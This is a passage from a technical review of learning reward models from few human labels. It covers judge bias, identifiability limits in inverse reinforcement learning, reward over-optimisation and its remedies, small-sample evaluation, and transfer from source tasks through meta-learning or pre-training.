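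One remedy is to calibrate the judge on human-labelled data first, but active selection can undo this. A bias towards length averages out if thorough answers are longer than their rivals in half the calibration pairs and shorter in the other half. But if the selection rule then favours pairs in which the thorough answer is longer, the bias looks like a preference for thoroughness.

Du and colleagues therefore take the bias into account when they choose the pairs. Write *A* for the information that all the labels would give about θ if the bias were known, *D* for the information about the bias, and *C* for the overlap between them. The information that remains about the human reward is

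$$I = A - C D^{-1} C^{\top}$$

Suppose the judge labels 100 near-ties, each with a thoroughness difference of one point, so that *A* = 25. If the thorough answer is also the longer one in every pair, then *C* and *D* are both 25 and *I* = 0. The judge's labels then give no information about what people want, and ten human labels on similar pairs would raise *I* only to 2.5. If the thorough answer is longer in 75 pairs and shorter by the same amount in the other 25, *I* is 18.75. With an even split, *I* is 25. A rule based only on *A* would rate all three sets of pairs as equally good.

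Their method, Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design, also gives more weight to reward errors that would change the resulting policy. In tests on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, it reduced regret by 29.1% on average compared with an active method that ignores the bias when selecting pairs but corrects for it afterwards. The figure therefore measures the benefit of accounting for the bias during selection, not the gain over random selection.

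The method uses earlier pairs, labelled by both people and the judge, to learn which features trigger the judge's bias. Du and colleagues show that errors in this step can make their choice of pairs worse than the simpler one. This step is harder for a personal reward model, because the judge's bias is its difference from one particular user. A judge that favours long answers is biased only for users who like short ones, and other people's labels can't show whether a new user is one of them.

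## What a few labels leave undetermined

A small set of labels leaves much of the reward function undetermined, even when the learner chooses its questions carefully. The source tasks and the design of the model determine the rest. An adapted reward can therefore agree with every target label and still train the wrong behaviour.

### Fitting every label with the wrong reward

The chatbot reward has one weight for thoroughness and one for plain language. Suppose the plainness weight starts at 0.5 because source users mildly liked plain language. A new user then judges ten pairs of answers. In each pair, the answers are equally plain, but one is a point more thorough. The labels move the thoroughness weight to 2 but leave the plainness weight at 0.5, because plainness never differs within a pair.

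The policy then has to choose between two answers, A and B. B is half a point less thorough than A and three points plainer. B's learned reward is higher by −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the policy writes B. If the source users had been indifferent to plain language, the plainness weight would be 0, B would score 1 lower than A, and the policy would write A. The target labels fit both reward models equally well, because both give the same probability to each of the ten choices. If the new user is a specialist who finds simplified language imprecise, and their true plainness weight is −1, B is worse than A by 4.

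Ten thousand more pairs of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, but a few pairs that differ in plainness probably would. In a neural network the two features share weights, so labels about thoroughness can also shift the reward for plain language. The source data still determine the direction of that shift, for example by whether source users who liked thorough answers tended to dislike simple wording.

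### What unlimited data would settle

Some of this ambiguity would remain even with perfect knowledge of how an expert behaves. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume an expert who maximises reward but keeps some randomness in its actions. For any function *v* of the state, they prove that the reward

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

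produces exactly the expert's policy π, where λ sets how random the expert is. The terms in *v* are potential-based shaping, averaged over where the action leads. In a maze with 49 squares and five actions, the reward has 245 values. The policy fixes 196 of them, because the five action probabilities in each square must add up to one, and the other 49 are free.

An action can be good in itself or good for where it leads. Somebody who walks to the fridge may want food or may enjoy walking. Setting *v* to zero gives the second explanation, that the expert values each step for its own sake. This explanation fits the walk perfectly but predicts the wrong behaviour once the fridge moves.

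Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between clips of every length, answered with Bradley–Terry errors, determine the reward of every transition that can occur. How often errors occur reveals the size of each gap in reward, while answers without errors would reveal only the order. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and a learner that knows only their order assigns them 3, 1 and 0. If the choice is between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the other two, the certain outcome is better under the true rewards (2 against an expected 1.5), but the gamble is better under the learned ones (1.5 against 1).

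This result requires comparing clips of different lengths, including a single step against an empty clip. Hejna and Sadigh's clips all last 25 steps, so comparing them can't determine any constant bonus per step, which matters when runs can end early. The result also requires many answers to each question. A user who answers thirty different questions once each gives little direct information about how strong any one preference is.

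### When the reward has to work under new dynamics

Much of this ambiguity is harmless until the dynamics change, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to different states.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on where an action led, the average reward learned from demonstrations could be anything wherever the dynamics differ from those in the demonstrations. Suppose pushing a door opens it 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it stuck, and the true reward is 1 for open and 0 for stuck. A learned reward of 0 for open and 9 for stuck has the same average, 0.9, so it fits an expert's demonstrations equally well. On a rusty door that opens half the time, the average is 0.5 under the true reward and 4.5 under the learned one. If waiting earns 0.7, waiting is now better under the true reward, but pushing is still better under the learned one. One comparison between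 an open door and a stuck one would expose this error, so a few comparisons can usefully supplement demonstrations.

Demonstrations under several dynamics also help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two sets of dynamics, or two different discount rates, can be enough to determine it up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when this fails. If one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong reward, that wrong reward will fit both experts' behaviour. The two environments must therefore respond to actions in sufficiently different ways.

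With limited data, the requirement that environments be "sufficiently different" is hard to meet. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, where state 1 earns a reward of 1 and state 0 earns nothing. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state, so the expert acts at random. In the second, one action in one state slightly changes the probability of each next state. Formally, these two environments identify the reward. But if the change is five percentage points, the expert picks the better action only about 51% of the time, while a reward with the sign reversed predicts 49%. Distinguishing the two rewards takes thousands of observed choices. In a new environment where the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1, a policy trained on the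 true reward stays 66% of the time and one trained on the reversed reward stays 36% of the time.

They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ that measures how differently the two environments respond to actions. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then in any new environment the loss is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{C \sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

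where *C* depends on the problem. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large. A reward from a single expert also has a guarantee, but only for dynamics close to the expert's own. Both are worst-case statements with enormous constants. For the standard kind of randomness, the two-expert bound contains the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ), which for four actions and γ = 0.9 is about 17 million. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's test on a windy grid, transfer improved as the wind, which blew in a different direction for each expert, got stronger. They used at least 1,000 demonstrations from each expert.

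Villin and colleagues, whose learner chooses the dynamics for each demonstration, separate the remaining error into two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other persists however many demonstrations there are, because it comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the available environments reveal. In their tests on random 20-state environments, after 100 demonstrations, a reward learned in one environment had a worst-case loss on unseen dynamics about six times that of a reward learned by choosing among ten very different environments. In mazes, their method often chose layouts in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that the squares it could reach were all worth the same.

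### When people don't choose as the model assumes

All of these results assume that the learner knows how people turn rewards into behaviour. Suppose someone discounts the future at γ = 0.9 and chooses a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 in ten steps, because the later reward is worth only 0.70 to them. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 would wrongly conclude that the later reward is below 1.11, and more choices of the same kind would make it more confident in that limit. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, for nearly all models of behaviour, assuming the wrong discount rate or dynamics can lead to a learned reward whose best policies differ from those of the true reward.

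Irrational behaviour is less of a problem than a wrong model of it. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), when the learner knew which kind of irrationality it faced, the differences between kinds were small compared with the damage from wrongly assuming that the person was noisily rational. A learner's wrong beliefs about which options the person had can do even more harm. Someone who buys peanuts because the shop has sold out of everything else may not like them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) reports that in the most extreme case the learner moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

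Researchers disagree about how much a small error in the human model matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model can still cause a huge error in the inferred reward. Their construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under an extra assumption, they prove a reassuring bound:

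$$\text{expected squared error in the reward parameters} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the human model}$$

Here *c* measures how sharply each choice constrains the reward parameters. In gridworlds and a lunar-landing game, including tests with human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach the opposite conclusion, that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". They argue that distance between parameters is a poor measure, since tripling a reward changes its parameters a lot but leaves the best policy the same. They also object to the assumption that a single reward fits the data best, and this objection is decisive when there are few labels. In the chatbot example, comparisons between equally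 plain answers do not constrain the plainness weight, so *c* is zero and the bound is infinite.

Learning the human model from the same data does not solve this problem. A person who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who perfectly minimises its negative. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that a learner biased towards simple explanations will always face degenerate solutions like this if it infers both the reward and the human model from the same behaviour.

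Comparisons have their own version of the problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because the difference is hard to notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in reward. Suppose A is truly best, B second and C worst, and people choose as follows:

| Pair | Share choosing the better answer |
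|---|---|
| A against B | 60% |
| A against C | 60% |
| B against C | 88% |

The majority is correct in every comparison, yet the fitted rewards put B above A. B's advantage over C is obvious and A's is subtle, so the only scores that roughly fit all three results give B the highest. Collecting more labels makes the wrong ranking more certain. Careful checking could fix it, but that takes a lot of effort, and halving a labeller's attention to a difference quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better. Xing also found a sign of uneven attention in human votes from Chatbot Arena, where some preferences were circular by more than chance would explain, a pattern that no single reward function can represent.

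Pooling judgements from different people causes another ambiguity. If half the source users rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and B is nobody's favourite. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, but then B is the favourite of half the users. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify such a mixture and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Several judgements linked to the same person can supply such a ranking, which is another reason to collect more than one from each source user.

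### How policy training exploits the errors

An error in the reward matters more once a policy trains on it, because training searches for whatever scores well, including responses that score well only by mistake. In the chatbot example, the learned weights are 2 for thoroughness and 0.5 for plainness, and the specialist's true weights are 2 and −1. Training first makes the answers more thorough, which raises the learned reward fastest. Suppose answers can gain at most three points of thoroughness. After that, the only way left to raise the learned reward is to simplify the language:

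| Answers compared with the start | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points more thorough | +6 | +6 |
| Also 4 points plainer | +8 | +2 |
| Also 8 points plainer | +10 | −2 |

Over-optimisation is the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Here it begins when the policy has made all the improvements that the labels tested and starts raising the learned reward through a feature that the labels didn't test.

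The endless Pong rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw in 2017 were an early case, but Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements in 2023. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained other reward models on its choices, and tracked the gold score as policies moved away from their starting behaviour. They measured that movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as its responses become less typical of the original. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the improvement took about four times the divergence. The score then declined. Later work found the same rise and fall when a language model learned directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model.

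Someone with few labels would want to know how far a policy can safely diverge from its starting point for a given number of labels. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not identify a rule for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds that later researchers have often taken the reward model as given, without asking how much divergence its data can support.

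### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to penalise uncertainty by having the policy maximise the learned reward minus a multiple of its estimated error. *RewardUQ* lists several variants, including discarding uncertain responses and training for the worst plausible reward. In the example, the last-layer Laplace method with a prior variance of 1 gives an uncertainty of about 3.0 for the difference between A and B, nearly all of it from plainness. Subtracting that from B's lead of 0.5 leaves −2.5, so the policy correctly keeps A. It would also keep A for a user who loves plain language, so penalising uncertainty makes some users miss real improvements.

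The penalty works only if the uncertainty estimate reflects what the target labels left untested. Disagreement between several adapted networks may not reflect this. If they all learned a plainness weight near 0.5 from the same source users, and no target label changes it, their predictions will agree even if that weight is wrong for the target user.

Another common remedy keeps the policy near its original behaviour by subtracting β times the KL divergence from the reward. If the original model was equally likely to write either of two answers, the new policy picks the one with the higher learned reward with probability

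$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{gap}/\beta}}$$

With β = 0.1, the policy chooses B 99% of the time because of B's mistaken lead of 0.5. With β = 5, it chooses B only 52% of the time, but it also chooses an answer that is truly better by 2 only 60% of the time. This method needs no uncertainty estimate, but it restrains well-tested and untested changes equally.

The remaining option is to collect new labels on the policy's current outputs. Once the policy starts writing plainer answers, comparisons begin to test plainness. If the specialist sees A and B and picks A, one gradient step of size 1 moves the weights from (2, 0.5) to (2.3, −1.4). That overshoots the true plainness weight of −1, but it stops the simplification. This is a good argument for spreading a small number of labels over training instead of collecting them all at the start, as Hejna and Sadigh do. Doing so requires labelling during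 training and a new round of policy training after each batch. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), citing work by Gao and colleagues, also reports that repeated retraining on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round gains less than the one before.

### Checking a reward model with few labels

A person who can supply 100 comparisons might set aside 50 for testing. If the adapted model predicts 65% of them correctly, the standard error is

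$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{50}} \approx 0.067$$

or about 7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 52% to 78%, so the model could be barely better than chance or very good. Halving the error takes 200 test comparisons.

Choosing between models is even harder. If two models are tested on separate comparisons, each needs about 750 for a gap between 65% and 60% accuracy to equal two standard errors. Testing both on the same pairs requires fewer comparisons, because only the pairs on which they differ affect the gap. If they differ on 15% of pairs, about 240 are enough. A one-point gap between models that differ on 10% of pairs requires about 4,000. One-point gains like those on PRISM can therefore show up in an average over hundreds of people but not in a test on any one of them.

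Using the test comparisons to choose settings inflates the measured accuracy. If ten models each have a true accuracy of 65% and their errors are independent, the highest score among them on 50 comparisons will be about 75%. With so few labels, it is safer to choose settings on source users held out of meta-training and to keep the target labels for adaptation and one final check.

Even a reward model's exact accuracy would not fully predict how well the policy does, because accuracy counts all pairs of answers equally, while the policy depends mostly on the answers near the top of the ranking. For example, a reward model might rank 19 of 20 answers perfectly but give the worst one the highest score. It orders 171 of the 190 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 90%, but a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer will pick the worst. A second model might put the best answer first and order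 the others at random. Its expected accuracy is only 55%, but the same policy will always pick the best answer.

The experimental evidence is also mixed. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' robot-arm test, the reward that explained the demonstrations better produced a less successful policy. Melikidze and colleagues compared eight methods of choosing response pairs. Their evidence is broader but indirect, because they fine-tuned their language models directly on the pairs and not on the reward models. Across all eight methods, the correlation between the reward model's gain and the fine-tuned model's gain is about zero. It rises to 0.8 when the one method that used no judge is left out. In this small sample, reward-model scores were informative for comparing similar methods of collecting data, but misleading when one method was quite different from the others.

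Test pairs can also miss the error entirely, as held-out comparisons between equally plain answers would miss the mistake about the specialist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its calibration and the behaviour it produces, as well as its held-out accuracy, because the data don't determine the reward in cases they don't cover. The most direct test is to train the policy and ask the target person to compare its responses with the original model's. These comparisons cover responses the policy actually gives, and they can be reused as training labels if the test fails. But the result from 50 comparisons still has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and collecting them requires a trained policy. People can also make the same mistakes as the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even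 when the answer is wrong, and a policy trained on such labels would pass this test too.

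## When earlier tasks help and when they mislead

Source tasks determine the parts of the reward function that the target labels do not, which helps only if the target resembles them. Meta-learning theory usually assumes that the source tasks and the target are independent draws from one distribution. In practice, the target is not chosen at random. Engineers often need a new reward model because the existing ones do not cover the task, and a chatbot's users may differ from the paid participants who supplied the source data.

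### How far the target can differ

If the value of a single reward weight learned from the source tasks is off by *b* for the target task, keeping it gives a squared error of *b*². Fitting the weight from scratch gives a squared error of roughly 4/*n* after *n* comparisons, if each comparison is a near-tie between answers that differ by one point on that weight's feature. Fitting from scratch therefore takes about 100 comparisons to match the source value's error when *b* is 0.2, 16 when *b* is 0.5, and 4 when *b* is 1.

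Combining the source value with the target labels can be more accurate than using either alone, but only if the learner gives the source value the right weight. When the source value is off by 1 and the learner has 16 target comparisons, the squared error is 0.25 using the target labels alone and 0.20 with the best combination. If the learner wrongly assumes the source value is accurate to within about 0.3 (a prior variance of 0.1), it gives the source value too much weight and the error rises to 0.53, which is an example of negative transfer.

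Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, give a bound for MAML that does not require the target to come from the same distribution. They compare MAML's starting point with the best possible one for the target, after a single gradient step from each on the same number of target labels. With *m* source tasks and *n* examples per task, the extra loss averages at most

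$$\frac{C}{mn} + 2D, \qquad D = \frac{4\alpha G^2}{m}\sum_i d(p, p_i) + (M + 2\alpha G^2)\; d\Big(p,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_i p_i\Big)$$

Here *p* is the target's distribution of examples and *p*ᵢ is that of source task *i*. The distance *d*, which runs from 0 to 1, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *M* is the largest possible loss, *G* the largest gradient, α the step size and *C* a factor that depends on the loss function and the number of labels in the step. More source data shrinks the first term but reduces *D* only if the new tasks are closer to the target.

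Suppose two source users judge the same kinds of pairs, and one picks the longer answer 90% of the time and the other 10%. With *M* = 1, *G* = 1 and α = 0.1, a new user who picks the longer answer half the time has *D* = 0.16, because the average of the two source users matches the new user. A second new user, identical to the first source user, has *D* = 0.64. For this second user, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. Putting all the training weight on the first source user would reduce *D* to 0. Fallah and colleagues therefore suggest giving more weight to source tasks known to resemble the target.

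The bound is too pessimistic to predict real errors. It applies to strongly convex losses, such as fitting a few weights with a penalty, but not to training whole neural networks. Two people with identical tastes are at the maximum distance of 1 if they never write the same prompt. Extra target labels do not reduce *D*, because the method takes one step however many labels it has. Taking more steps reduces the effect of a bad starting point.

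Variety among the source tasks has costs as well as benefits. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) treats each language as a task and proves that MAML's learned starting point comes close to the ideal one. The error bound grows in proportion to how much the gradients differ between languages, and it is finite only if the comparisons in every language vary in every feature of the reward. Barreto and colleagues note that when people all agree, a model that distinguishes between them predicts no better and will generally need more data.

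### Transfer between preference datasets

Weak-to-strong training trains a large model on labels from a smaller one. It is a test case for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used it to train reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others without any target labels. The study covered three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each source dataset, a small model learned from the true labels on half of the training data, then labelled the other half for a model with about 8 billion parameters.

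A gain on the source dataset did not reliably carry over to other datasets. In one Qwen experiment, the large model beat its small teacher by 0.3 points on the source dataset, HelpSteer3, and by 4.7 points on UltraFeedback, but was 2.6 points worse than the teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

Weak labels caused only a small part of the difficulty. Le and colleagues also trained the large models on true labels, and the Llama model then predicted these percentages of choices correctly:

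| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

Across all six datasets and both model families, training on another dataset's true labels instead of the target's own lowered scores by 5.2 points on average. The drop was much larger for helpfulness (8.4 points) than for harmlessness (2.0 points). The target dataset's own labels are not always the best ones to train on. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, the Llama model scored 89.3% after training on that dataset's own labels but 96.5% after training on a smaller dataset called RAIL.

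The datasets share a category but differ in many other ways. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens and preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic Helpful. The labelling rules differ too, so the experiments can't show which difference caused the loss. Le and colleagues cut the average loss due to weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2 by penalising the large model for moving its internal representations far from their pre-trained state. The loss from using the wrong dataset remained, and removing it would require giving the reward model some information about the target.

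Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, studied policies instead of reward models. In their main test, language models learned to summarise Reddit posts and then had to summarise news articles. Each model first imitated example summaries and then learned from comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, while GRPO trains it against a separate reward model. An AI judge compared the results with human-written summaries. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the percentages of comparisons won were:

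| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Imitating Reddit summaries | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| The same, then DPO on Reddit comparisons | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| The same, then GRPO on Reddit comparisons | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| Imitating Reddit and news summaries, then DPO on Reddit comparisons | 87.7 | 68.5 |
| Imitation and DPO with machine-made Reddit data | 90.5 | 62.9 |
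| Imitation and DPO with machine-made news data | 95.8 | 78.5 |

DPO added 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, so about three-quarters of its gain transferred. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO over-specialises to the source because it scores 32 points lower on news than on Reddit, but the untrained model already had a gap of 29 points. GRPO's gap is only 4 points, yet it scores almost the same as DPO on news, so DPO's larger gap mainly reflects its higher score on Reddit. A second model, OLMo, provides better evidence of specialisation. Its gap grew from 3 points to 21 when DPO on Reddit comparisons followed training to imitate both kinds of summary.

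A larger model produced the machine-made news data by writing a new summary for each article. In training, the new summary was labelled as better than the original, so nobody had to judge any news summaries. Using a tenth of this data worked almost as well, with a score of 77.1%. However, the summaries became much more alike. About 10% followed a stock pattern beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human-written ones. Data from a capable model can therefore help a learner with no target labels a lot, but the learner also picks up that model's writing patterns.

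### The case for ordinary pre-training

If source data help this much without meta-learning, the simplest method is to train one reward model on everything available and fine-tune it on the target labels. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a language model that reads two responses and names the better one. The model first learns to write pairs of responses to prompts, which requires no preference labels, and then learns from 400,000 general comparisons. After fine-tuning on 3,000 comparisons of summaries, it predicted 75.6% of choices correctly, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset.

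In a separate test, Wang and colleagues varied the unlabelled data used in the first stage and then fine-tuned on 5,000 comparisons of summaries:

| Unlabelled pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None (an ordinary reward model) | 56.5% |
| 100,000 general pairs, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs, including summaries | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

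The benefit shrank as the source data became less like the target, but even the least similar data helped. The reward model in the first row also has a different design, so not all of the 11-point gain over that row comes from the source data.

An older debate about why MAML works also bears on whether plain pre-training is enough. MAML's starting point might let the whole network change quickly, or the network might already compute useful features and only have to combine them differently. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) by freezing every layer except the last while a MAML-trained network adapted to new image categories. Accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per category, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five.

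Raghu and colleagues then trained a version of MAML called ANIL, whose inner loop changes only the last layer. It roughly matched MAML on images and simple control tasks, and it adapted about four times as fast. MRM's personal weights rely on the same idea. Meta-learning still matters when features are reused, because the outer loop has to produce useful ones. They also found that features from joint training on all tasks did worse than random ones.

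Reusing features works less well when the new task comes from a different kind of data. For example, if a robot's reward model has never represented how hard a door closes, it can't learn to penalise slamming by reweighting its existing features. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, which adapts every layer except the last, did better than both MAML and ANIL when tested on a different kind of data.

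Later work found that pre-trained networks with a newly fitted last layer could beat many meta-learning methods on images. *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?* (Miranda, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on 21 benchmarks, using the same network and optimiser for both approaches and training each until it stopped improving. It measured a benchmark's variety by how much its tasks differed in which network weights mattered most. On average, pre-training did better on benchmarks with low variety, and MAML did better on those with high variety. Both average leads were only about a tenth of a standard deviation across tasks.

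The two approaches differed much more on individual benchmarks than on average. Pre-training led by up to 1.3 standard deviations on images of textures, and MAML by up to 1.0 on images of aircraft. Variety alone can't explain why the leader changed, since both benchmarks counted as low in variety. Someone choosing between the two approaches would learn more from testing both on held-out source tasks than from the averages.

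In reward learning, meta-learning has outperformed alternatives in several tests. For example, MandRIL did better than ordinary pre-training, and MRM did better than a version of itself without meta-learning. With 100 comparisons in the target language, Lin and colleagues improved win rates by up to 33.4% over standard methods, and some advantage remained with more than 1,000 comparisons.

Each of these targets had few labels, whereas the GRAM result used thousands. Meta-learning also has an advantage when source tasks conflict, because pooling them averages the conflicts away. But the evidence does not settle whether meta-learning is better than pooling. Wang and colleagues did not test a meta-learned starting point, and Lin and colleagues' largest gain is over standard training in the target language, so it combines the benefits of extra languages and MAML.

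### Detecting negative transfer with few labels

The basic check of whether source tasks help is to train a second reward model on the same target labels but without the source tasks, and compare the two. When labels are few, cross-validation allows each one to be used for both training and testing. With 100 comparisons, one can train both models on 80 and test them on the other 20, doing this five times with a different 20 held out each time. The final reward model can then use all 100.

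Suppose the two models disagree on 30 of the 100 comparisons, and the model trained from scratch is right on 20 of those. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 10% of the time. For a split of 21 to 9, the figure is 4%. A hundred labels can therefore be enough to detect a difference of about 12 percentage points in accuracy, but not a difference of two or three.

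Testing the source model before adaptation needs fewer labels, because the model has not seen any target labels yet and all of them can be used for the test. For a jointly trained reward model, 17 or fewer correct answers out of 50 would be a strong sign that the target's preferences run against those of the source tasks. A low score is weaker evidence of this for a MAML starting point, which may score poorly until it adapts, as MandRIL's did.

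Some harm may also show up only in behaviour and not in label accuracy. For example, Hejna and Sadigh's door-closing robot needlessly grasped the handle. Detecting such harm requires training a policy on each reward model and comparing what the policies do.

If the source tasks mislead, the learner can reduce their influence without discarding them all. It can take more adaptation steps or weaken the penalty for leaving the starting point, using cross-validation to choose the number of steps or the strength of the penalty. It can also give less weight to source tasks that conflict with the target labels, much as Meta-PO does with earlier users.

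With few labels, some of this apparent similarity is luck. If 100 source users have tastes unrelated to the target's, and each agrees with any given target label half the time, about two will still match at least 15 of 20 labels. Spreading the weight over many reasonably similar source users is therefore safer than copying the best match. Keeping a model trained from scratch among the candidates gives the learner a fallback if no source user is really similar.

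### Counting the source labels

Published savings usually count only target labels. If source and target labels cost the same, the source data pay for themselves after

$$\frac{\text{source labels}}{\text{labels saved per target task}}$$

target tasks. Compared with PEBBLE, Hejna and Sadigh's 1.5 million source comparisons saved an average of around 15,500 target comparisons on each simulated manipulation task, so they would break even after 97 new tasks. At the pace that Christiano and colleagues reported, people would have needed about 1,500 hours to label the source comparisons, which a program did instead.

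GRAM uses 400,000 general comparisons and saves 89,000 per task if one accepts the slightly lower accuracy, so the total saved would exceed the number used by the fifth task. The general comparisons were also free to reuse because they came from an existing public dataset. Negative transfer increases the number of tasks needed. If the source data bring no saving on one target task in four, GRAM needs six tasks to save as many comparisons as it used, and the robot data need 129.

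Paying more won't get many more target labels for a personal reward model, so it can be worth buying source labels even when they far outnumber the target labels they replace. How many to buy depends on how many later users resemble the people who supplied the source labels.
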